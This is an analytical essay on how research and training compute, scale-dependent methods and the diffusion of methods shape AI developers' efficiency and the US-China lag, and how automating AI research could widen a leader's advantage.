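Scale dependence can distort the simplest estimates of r, which attribute all growth in efficiency to research even if larger training runs produced part of it.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but argues that the distortion is small in the figures AI companies themselves use. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and newer methods in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scaling, it should train a model using the new methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.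 On a log scale, that is about three quarters of the recorded gain.

The distortion is much smaller than in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction because the comparison covers one year instead of a decade. Both the older and newer methods use Transformers, so the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs doesn't affect the result. Davidson thinks companies probably make such comparisons every few months, when training compute has had even less time to grow. If so, rumored tenfold yearly gains can't come mostly from scaling up old methods. But Davidson is guessing how the companies measure these gains, and asks them to publish results from scaled-down tests.

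The company has measured the effect of the new methods at its own scale. Even if Davidson is right, a follower with a tenth of the compute may get less from them. Davidson's argument therefore supports predicting faster progress for a leader whose compute stops growing, but it does not remove the leader's advantage in benefiting from public methods.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a different objection, suggesting that developers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. A research team that expects its next training run to be several times larger has good reason to look for methods that will work at that size. Had compute been constant, the same researchers might have found other methods. The large share of scale-dependent methods in the past would then partly reflect what developers were looking for. This is hard to check, because nobody knows what they would have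 found with constant compute, but it weakens any prediction that progress must stop when training runs stop growing. A follower short of chips might also find efficient methods that a developer with more chips has neglected, though it would keep that advantage only until the other developer copied them.

Scaling may also make methods easier to recognize. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, whereas a researcher working at small scale might have missed the difference. A follower that reaches the leader's former scale may therefore find some of the leader's methods with much less skill and effort than the leader needed.

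### Progress without much larger training runs

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction ends in 2023, and the sources of progress may have changed since. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 work on scaling that the Chinchilla rule corrected. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, which makes the models seem less efficient than they are by the same factor.

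This matters for the identification problem because it separates improvements in capabilities from increases in training compute, which used to happen together. If capabilities keep improving quickly without a matching increase in training compute, larger runs of old methods can't explain most of the improvement. Epoch AI made a similar observation about 2025 in its essay and thought better data was the more likely cause.

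Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic needs compute mainly to discover methods. A leader's advantage would then come less from the size of its training runs than from the number and size of its experiments. Kaplan can see Anthropic's internal data, so his statements are informed, but they do not measure how much slower progress would have been with less research compute.

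A sudden change of pace can also be informative if the inputs are known. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. On a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code, log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs, better methods or more suitable data could each have caused this. An analyst who knew each model's training compute could start to tell these causes apart, but would also need to know how much OpenAI spent on experiments in the preceding months to judge whether research compute was responsible.

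### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions if only one kind of compute changes at a time:

| Change | Progress comes with time | Discovery needs research compute | Benefit needs training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs stop growing, research compute keeps growing | Efficiency grows as before | Efficiency grows as before | Efficiency stops growing |
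| Research compute stops growing, training runs keep growing | Efficiency grows as before | Efficiency growth slows | Efficiency grows as before |
| A follower gets all the leader's methods but has a tenth of its training compute | Same efficiency as the leader | Same efficiency as the leader | Lower efficiency than the leader |

A general chip shortage would not be enough to show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute. Whitfill and colleagues derive from their model that AI time horizons grow in proportion to compute, so slower growth in compute would slow progress too. But a shortage would probably reduce training runs, experiments and hiring together, and an observer could not tell which reduction had slowed progress.

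The benefit part is fairly easy to test. A company could train models with its methods from 2023 and from 2026 at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, and calculate the saving at each size. If the saving is the same at every size, s is zero for the newer methods. If the saving grows with size, the slope gives s. The six runs would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2% of one training run of 10²⁶. This test would extend Davidson's scaled-down test to several sizes and also show how much a smaller developer could gain from copying the leader's current methods.

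Discovery is harder to test because companies normally give more compute to their most promising projects. To test it, a company would have to assign research compute at random. It could divide comparable teams into groups, giving some a quarter of the usual compute and limiting the size of others' experiments. The groups would not share results for six months, after which the company could test every team's methods in training runs of the same sizes. If progress depends on the square root of research compute, teams with a quarter of the compute should achieve about half the efficiency gain (in logs). If compute does not matter, they should do as well as the rest. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* argues for experiments of this kind because earlier studies relied on flawed data.

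Outsiders can't run this experiment, and AI companies hold most of the records that would help, as James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Anthropic has started to publish how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One company's figures will probably show everything rising together, as usual. Figures from several companies whose research compute grows at different rates would be more informative, especially if a delayed data center or a failed chip delivery slowed one company's compute growth for reasons unrelated to its research.

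## How much algorithmic progress is shared, and what observed gaps show

Research compute gives a leader better methods than its rivals only if the rivals don't soon get the same methods. Researchers can look for these advantages by comparing how much performance different developers get from the same training compute. They can also measure how far followers lag behind the leader, and check whether a model with spillovers or one without them better predicts that lag.

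### Which developers get more from their compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. They left out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. With y as a model's score, adjusted for guessing, they fitted the equation

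ln(y/(1−y)) = a + 0.79 log₁₀ C + P + D + M.

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, and a is a constant. C is training compute, and each tenfold increase in it adds 0.79 to the log-odds. P, which Mertens and colleagues call shared progress, depends only on the period in which the model came out. D, which they call the developer's "secret sauce", depends only on the model's developer. M is the remainder specific to the individual model.

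Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 gives the equivalent change in compute, in powers of ten. P rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, so models in the last period needed about 7.5 times less compute for the same score. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year between the midpoints of the two periods, close to older estimates of algorithmic progress. The estimate is rough, though, since P is slightly higher in the middle period than in the last, which would mean that shared progress stopped in early 2024.

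The differences between developers are larger. The study's headline figure, a factor of up to 61, compares the most efficient developers with a group of small ones, not with each other. The table below converts some of the estimates of D into compute. The last column shows the results with D one standard error below and above each estimate.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Range |
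|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 61 | 47 to 78 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 1.4 to 79 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.3 to 60 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 4 to 12 |
| Google | 6 | 4 to 11 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1.2 to 4.4 |

For a forecast of leads, the ranges matter more than the estimates. OpenAI's range includes both no advantage over Qwen and a tenfold one. Microsoft and Nvidia have the clearest secret sauce, but in this period they were known for efficient small models and did not have the best large ones. Efficiency also varied between individual models from the main developers. After adjusting for period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

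Calling P "shared" progress is also misleading, because P includes any improvement that developers have in common, whether or not they got it from each other. Even two companies that share nothing end up a constant factor apart if their research compute grows at the same rate. The regression would count their common growth as P and the constant factor as D, even though neither company learned anything from the other. A large D doesn't show that a lead is growing, because the equation holds each developer's advantage fixed for the whole period. Mertens and colleagues had too few models per developer to test whether that advantage changed.

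### Is the frontier mostly compute?

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They compare the best model of their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3. By these estimates, the contribution from compute was larger than the total gain, and GPT-4.5 was surprisingly inefficient.

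The apparent inefficiency may come from an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI has not published a figure, and the study uses an outside guess of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 5,000 times as much as Llama 2. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a later and very large model from xAI, used only 5 × 10²⁶, and calls that estimate speculative. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and most of the apparent inefficiency disappears.

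To address this problem, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from that source. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and compute still seemed to account for most of the gain. But they put DeepSeek-V3 at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, while Epoch AI estimates 3.3 × 10²⁴. They probably multiplied the amount of training text by all of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about one in eighteen of its parameters on each word. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope of 0.79, compute explains only about a quarter of the gain from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3. Better methods and data must explain the rest. The same mistake would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, so its factor of 2.3 is probably too low.

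Mertens and colleagues find that methods matter more below the frontier. Among the main developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and shared and private progress contributed about equally. But some of this reduction depends on a larger model, which Nvidia cut down and then retrained by distillation from the original to make Minitron. Minitron's compute figure is so low that it seems to cover only the retraining.

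The study's estimates also depend on its choice of test, and a single test can favor developers who prepare their models for it. When Mertens and colleagues used a mathematics test instead, shared progress rose to 11-fold and the spread between individual models to 186-fold. The study also measures only training compute, so it can't show whether the efficient developers got their methods from more experiments, better researchers or other companies' models. It therefore can't show whether a leader with more research compute should expect a larger D.

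### How far behind the followers are

The measured time lag depends on the method used, because developers release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. Suppose a leader's models score 140 in January and 150 in July, and a follower's model scores 145 in October. The follower is nine months behind if its model is matched with the January model, which it beats. It is three months behind if the lag is counted from July, when the leader passed 145. A line fitted to the leader's two models reaches 145 in April, which gives a lag of six months. scaling01 discusses these three options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the fitted line.

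The published estimates differ partly for this reason:

| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best US and Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Best closed and open models (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Best closed and open models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |

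Epoch AI bases all of these figures on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the follower's best model and finds the last day when the leader's best model was no better. This resembles counting from July in the example, so it tends to give short lags. The 2026 figure for open models is lenient in another way, because Epoch counts a model as having caught up unless the leader's is better by a statistically significant margin. Without that allowance, the lag is six months.

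The same data support an even longer lag. In early 2026 the best open models were on average 8 points behind on the index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make roughly the same improvement, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

That is close to the estimate from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

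The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and a test on which both models score near the maximum can show only a small gap between them. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

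For the same reason, a small gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean a short lag. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports, quoting Stanford University's AI Index, that the gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March. CAISI measured the eight-month lag a month later.

### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

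Press accounts describe a large drop in the American lead over China. The German broadcaster DW reports that China has gone from up to five years behind to a few months behind. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that some experts put the lead at three years or more in 2022, and that it had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" by July 2026, after new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article. But by November, *America and China*, an essay by the technology writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, again put the lead at six to nine months.

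The measured lags have changed less. The longest gap Epoch AI measured, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. By December 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old, and CAISI also found an eight-month lag in April 2026. The early estimates of a lag of years were opinions, and the July 2026 estimate of "weeks" was a first impression of newly released models. The lag seems to have fallen in 2024 and mostly stayed between four and nine months since then, with no clear trend.

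The capability gap can grow even when the lag in months is steady, because the frontier has sped up. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scored only about 4 points more than GPT-4 had 15 months earlier. A seven-month lag equals about 2 points at that pace and 8 points at the current pace. If a point means about the same at both ends of the scale, which is uncertain, followers have fallen further behind in capability even though their lag in months has not grown.

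This is some evidence against the simplest version of shared progress, in which faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag. If the lag held steady, something must have offset that effect, perhaps a growing American compute advantage or methods that spread more slowly than before.

### What the compute ratios count

To predict a lag, a forecaster needs the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's. Published figures for the United States and China range from less than 4 to more than 100, mostly because their sources count different things.

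- **Chips in each country.** The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of 5. Freedom Frequency gives a ratio of about 7 for compute capacity in late 2026, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives 9. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* had put it at about 10.
- **Chips at one developer.** Parrack estimates that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of a leading Chinese one, because more companies share the American total. The ratio depends on which companies one picks. The AI Futures Project gave Google about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%.
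- **New chips.** Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. That is a ratio of between 43 and 111.

Chip production is a poor measure of what Chinese developers can use today, since they also have older chips, imported chips, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. It is a better guide to the future, because if those other sources were no longer available, the ratio of chips in use would gradually move towards the ratio of chips produced. Freedom Frequency says that the gap in compute capacity is already widening. The rise from 5 to 9 in the national estimates can't confirm this, because the sources may treat smuggled, rented and older chips differently.

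Differences between the national figures hardly affect the predicted lag. The lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so raising the ratio from 7 to 10 lengthens the lag by less than a fifth. But using a company ratio of 3.5 instead of a national ratio of 9 shortens it by more than two fifths.

### Predicted and observed lags

The table below applies the earlier time-lag formulas for full sharing and for no spillovers, assuming that training and research compute grow fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold.

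| Compute ratio | Lag with full sharing | Lag with own research only |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (leading companies, Parrack) | 6 months | 11 months |
| 5 (countries, AI Futures Project) | 8 months | 14 months |
| 7 (countries, Freedom Frequency) | 9 months | 17 months |
| 9 (countries, Parrack) | 11 months | 19 months |
| 10 (countries, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*) | 11 months | 20 months |

If a country's algorithmic progress comes only from its own research, the predicted lag is more than a year at any national ratio, well above the four to nine months that most measurements give. Even if all progress is shared, the predicted lag is too long at a ratio of 9, though this depends on how fast efficiency grows. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Epoch AI's newer estimate suggests, full sharing gives a lag of about eight months, which matches CAISI's figure.

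The company ratio is a better guide to training compute, because one company trains each model. It also allows a larger role for private methods, since an eight-month lag falls between the two predictions. But it may be the wrong ratio for research. If methods spread freely among American companies and among Chinese ones but never between the two countries, each developer benefits from its whole country's experiments. The methods gap then depends on the national ratio of 9, while the training gap depends on the company ratio of 3.5. Together they predict a lag of about 14 months. The observed lag is much shorter, so either many methods do spread between the countries or researchers within each country share less than this assumes.

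Estimates for individual models fit the formulas even less well. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, and Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that Epoch AI estimates took about a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. With equal methods, that ratio would have put Qwen3 almost two years behind, but it was 2 points behind on Epoch AI's index, or less than two months at the current pace. Alibaba may have had better methods, xAI may have used its compute badly, and Qwen3 may have learned from stronger models' outputs. The compute figure for Grok 4 could also be far off.

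### What a steady lag leaves open

The AI Futures Project argues that the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other because "algorithmic secrets are leaky." Leaks would keep the companies close, but so would similar amounts of compute. A follower with half the leader's compute would be only six months behind even if it discovered everything itself.

Even when the compute ratio is known, we can infer little about the rate of diffusion from a lag. The next table gives the diffusion rate that would produce each lag in the long run, calculated from the gap equation with β = 1, a compute ratio of 3.5 and the same growth rates as before.

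| Observed lag | Share of the methods gap that spillovers close in a month | Share of the follower's efficiency growth from spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | All of it, at once | 63% |
| 7 months | 23% | 55% |
| 8 months | 10% | 45% |
| 9 months | 5% | 32% |
| 11 months | None | 0% |

A two-month difference in the lag is enough to change the implied share of the gap that rivals close each month from a quarter to a twentieth. Published measurements of DeepSeek V4 differ by more than two months. The share of progress that comes from spillovers is somewhat less sensitive to the lag, but it is below the 81% in Gan's calibration at every lag in the table.

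The eight-month lag could also arise without private methods. If methods are scale-dependent, as in the earlier example with s = 0.39, a compute ratio of 3.5 would produce a lag of a little over eight months even with full sharing.

Changes in the lag could be more informative than its length. For instance, if American companies blocked Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs, and the compute ratio stayed the same, a growing lag would suggest that access to those outputs had been important. But chip controls, reasoning models, distillation and the use of AI in research have all affected the race since 2023, so their effects are hard to separate. CFR suggests that the use of AI in research may already be widening the gap.

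Outsiders also see only part of the leader's progress. CAISI compares publicly released models, and Epoch AI can score only those with enough public benchmark results. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their best models, which makes the gap look smaller. Suppose American companies hold their models back for three months longer than Chinese companies do. An eight-month lag between released models would then mean an 11-month lag between the best models each side has, which is the lag predicted for a compute ratio of 3.5 if each side relies only on its own research.

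## What changes when AI systems do the research

A company that wants more human researchers has to compete with its rivals to hire them. Once an AI system can do a researcher's work, the company can run as many copies as its chips allow, and each improvement in its algorithms lets the same chips run more copies. Its supply of research labor then depends on its own compute and algorithms. The leader is usually ahead in both, so automation could make its lead much larger.

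### Research labor made from compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write a developer's research labor as

L = H + AK/u.

H is the number of human researchers, and A is the developer's efficiency. K is inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, and u is how much of it one AI researcher needs with base-year methods. The number of AI researchers is therefore AK/u. A developer with enough chips for 1,000 of them can run 2,000 on the same chips once A has doubled. As the number of AI researchers grows, H matters less.

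If a developer spends a fixed share of its research compute, R, on running AI researchers, its research labor is proportional to A times R. Putting this into the Jones equation as the research input gives

dA/dt = θ(AR)^λ A^(1−β) = θR^λ A^(1−(β−λ)).

The right-hand form is the original equation with β − λ in place of β. Ideas still get harder to find, but better methods also supply more researchers to look for them, which offsets part of the difficulty. If r, the ratio λ/β, is below 1, then β − λ is positive and the earlier solution for two developers that share nothing still applies. For a leader with c times the follower's research compute, the efficiency ratio approaches

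A₁/A₂ → c^(λ/(β−λ)) = c^(r/(1−r)).

Without automation, the ratio approached c^r. For a tenfold compute advantage, the difference is small at low r and enormous at high r:

| Returns to research (r) | Long-run efficiency ratio without automation | Long-run efficiency ratio with full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 100 | No ceiling |

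At r = 1, the log gap grows steadily, as it does in Romer's equation. Above 1, each gain speeds up the next, and under the equation efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date, which comes earlier for the leader. No real developer could reach infinite efficiency. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so we can't use them to determine whether a ceiling exists.

Reaching a high ceiling may also take years. The next table assumes equal starting methods and ten times as much research compute for the leader, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1. In every column, the leader's efficiency initially grows threefold a year.

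| Years | No automation, compute grows fourfold a year | Automation, constant compute | Automation, compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 40 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 480 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 19 | 6,200 |
| Long run | 6.3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If chip supplies stopped growing, automation would make little difference to the lead in the first two years. The dramatic figures come from combining automation with rapidly growing compute. They also depend on the assumptions that AI researchers can replace humans completely, that nothing leaks, and that experiments never delay the research. On the other hand, the derivation accounts for the number of AI researchers but not for increases in their intelligence, which would make the feedback stronger.

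### How a steady lag becomes a growing gap

Automating research does not change the long-run time lag between leader and follower if methods stay private. The follower still makes the same progress as the leader after a delay, whether humans or AI systems make the discoveries. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and both grow their compute fourfold each year, the lag is 20 months either way.

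The gap in effective compute still grows, because the leader makes more progress in those 20 months. If compute grows at the logarithmic rate g_R, efficiency grows in the long run at the rate r·g_R without automation and r·g_R/(1−r) with it. At r = 0.5, efficiency doubles each year without automation and quadruples with it. The 20-month lag then corresponds to a 100-fold gap in effective compute with automation, compared with 32-fold without it.

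The same arithmetic applies to the eight-month lag that CAISI measured between American and Chinese models, if the follower stays exactly eight months behind while both developers speed up:

| Speed of progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | Ratio at an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 12-fold | 5.2 |
| Twice as fast | 144-fold | 27 |
| Three times as fast | 1,728-fold | 144 |

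If the leader makes two years of progress in one year, an eight-month lag is as bad as a sixteen-month lag used to be. A government that tracks the lead only in months could miss this. Cunningham and colleagues warn that model providers with relatively small differences in technical skill could end up with very different capabilities and power.

### From a compute lead to a speed lead

Amodei argues that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In the equations, such a lead lasts by itself only if r is at least 1. If r is lower, a developer's head start over a rival with equal compute still fades, though automation makes it fade more slowly.

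Parrack's argument depends on compute rather than on being early. Parrack thinks the real American advantage over China is a lead of several years in compute, while the lead in research is only a few months. As AI gets better at research, more compute means more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American company's 3.5-fold compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. These figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, or a λ of about 0.5.

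Parrack uses this to argue that the United States has room to slow down for safety. By these figures, the American company could match its rival's speed with 29% of its own research compute. With 57%, it would use twice as much research compute as the rival and move about 1.4 times as fast, leaving the rest for safety and security. That reserve is valuable only if the rival can't catch up by other means. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its companies' compute while the United States could not, which would shrink the 3.5-fold advantage.

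How the leader slows down also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the week after the company restricted work on its Astra model in August. Compute for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but compute for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline. A limit on total research compute, which Parrack suggests, would be harder to get around than a limit on one model.

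Parker Whitfill doubts that self-improvement would secure a lead. If a company uses one model to build a second, and the second to build a third, a follower that gets hold of the third can use it to build a fourth without having paid for the earlier ones. To prevent this, the leader would need a legal or technical way to stop rivals from using its model for AI research, and Whitfill asked whether anyone had explained how a leader could do that.

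The Jones equation shows how much this matters. If the follower can run the leader's current model on its own chips, its research input is A₁R₂ instead of A₂R₂. Its efficiency then grows at the rate θ(A₁R₂)^λ/A₂^β, while the leader's grows at θ(A₁R₁)^λ/A₁^β. Setting the two rates equal cancels A₁^λ and leaves

(A₁/A₂)^β = c^λ, so A₁/A₂ = c^r.

This is the same ceiling as without automation, and it holds even if r is above 1. If the follower can use the leader's AI researchers, automation gives the leader no extra advantage. The follower stays behind only because it has fewer chips to run those researchers on.

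The leader's obvious response is to keep its best models to itself. The Rundown AI notes that companies can use frontier models internally before anyone else has them. If the follower can use only models that are d years old, the ratio becomes c^r·e^(rgd), where g is the long-run growth rate of the leader's efficiency. The table gives the results for a tenfold compute advantage and fourfold yearly growth in compute.

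| Follower's access to the leader's AI researchers | Efficiency ratio, r = 0.5 | Time lag, r = 0.5 | Efficiency ratio, r = 0.8 | Time lag, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 months | 10,000 | 20 months |
| Models four months old | 4.0 | 16 months | 28 | 10 months |
| Current models | 3.2 | 15 months | 6.3 | 7 months |

Access to even four-month-old models eliminates most of the leader's advantage in methods. Whitfill's doubt therefore applies strongly to a leader that sells its best models or can't protect them from theft, but much less to one that can keep them secret for years. Parrack accepts the point about theft and says the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy models and methods overnight.

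The table applies to a follower that has the model itself and can run as many copies as its own chips allow. A follower that pays for access uses the leader's chips instead, and the leader can limit how much the follower buys. A company might also sell only weaker models, or ones that are good at other work but poor at research.

### If AI also speeds up copying

AI systems can help a follower read papers, rebuild methods and test them on its own models, so the diffusion rate δ may rise along with the speed of research. In the earlier example of the gap equation, the leader's own research tripled its efficiency every year, the follower's doubled it, and δ was 0.5 per year. Automation could change that example in several ways:

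| Change | Long-run efficiency ratio | Time lag in methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 9 months |
| Research twice as fast | 5.1 | 9 months |
| Research and copying both twice as fast | 2.25 | 4 months |
| Research twice as fast, copying four times as fast | 1.5 | 2 months |

If AI speeds up research and copying equally, the leader and the follower both progress faster, but the ratio of the leader's algorithmic efficiency to the follower's stays the same. That ratio grows only if AI speeds up research more than copying.

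AI agents may help followers more than leaders, at least at first. They do best on tasks with a clear goal and a quick check of the result. A follower reproducing a known method has both, because it knows roughly what the method does and how well it should work, while a leader looking for something new may have neither. But secrecy could offset this advantage, as could steps that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for the leader to release a model.

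When r is above 1, a fixed δ eventually becomes too small to keep the gap from widening. The coefficient k, the extra growth a leader gets from each unit of the log gap, is then positive and roughly equal to (λ − β) times the leader's growth rate. If λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 and efficiency grows threefold a year, k is about 0.11 per year, far below a δ of 0.5. But k rises as progress accelerates, and it passes 0.5 when efficiency grows about 150-fold a year. If copying accelerates in proportion to research, δ also rises, and k may never exceed it.

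### When experiments are the bottleneck

AI systems that do research still need chips to test their ideas. A large team of them can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing tests better, but only if labor can substitute for experiments. Otherwise, the extra researchers mostly wait for chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labor and compute can replace each other. Above 1, they replace each other easily, and below 1, the scarcer one limits progress. Whitfill and Wu work out when AI progress would run away if the stock of chips stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, progress runs away when r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's weight in research must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, progress runs away only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible.

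They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay in this period. The question is how strongly companies responded by using more compute per employee, and the answer depends on how one counts compute:

- In the first model, the research input is total research compute. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labor and compute are good substitutes.
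- In the second, it is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, or research compute divided by training compute. These experiments became more expensive as models grew. This gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, or no substitution at all.

The data can't show which is right. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took only about a tenth of research and development compute, implies a very different ratio. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. But the assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill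 and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

The conflict affects leads differently than it affects speed, because a bottleneck in experiments slows both developers, but the leader also has more chips for experiments. The next table again assumes a tenfold compute advantage and private methods. In the middle case, σ is 1 and AI labor has a weight of one third, in line with Ho and Whitfill's figures.

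| r | Experiments are a hard limit (σ below 1) | Labor has a weight of one third (σ = 1) | Labor alone is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 | No ceiling |

A hard limit prevents an explosive lead but restores the earlier ratios, so the leader keeps everything its compute advantage gave it before automation.

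In the second model, a developer with ten times the research compute and ten times the training compute of its rival can run only the same number of near-frontier experiments, because each of its experiments is ten times as large. If the number of these experiments limits progress, the larger developer finds methods no faster, and its advantage in methods fades. To keep that advantage, it would have to devote a larger share of its compute to research. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates therefore differ on whether a compute advantage helps a developer discover methods at all, as well as on whether progress could run away.

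Training compute may also limit how much better algorithms can help. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to a level set by the size of the training run, so effective compute can't exceed C². Automated research would bring both developers to that limit. A leader with ten times the training compute would then have 100 times the effective compute, however high r is.

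Automation could also produce only a short burst of progress. If two parts of the training process each take half the compute and AI systems can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double. A leader that automates this work first gains at most a twofold efficiency advantage, which it loses when the follower automates the same work.

### What AI companies have measured

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewing about 15 employees and examining staffing, training compute and the performance of models, including unreleased ones.

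METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the change is a judgment. Tadepalli disputes it, arguing that research compute probably grew too.

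The study covers only one company, so it provides evidence about speed but little about leads. Anthropic may be pulling away from its rivals, or they may all be accelerating together. METR's figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers, which might suggest that Anthropic has accelerated more than the rest. METR offers two other possible explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

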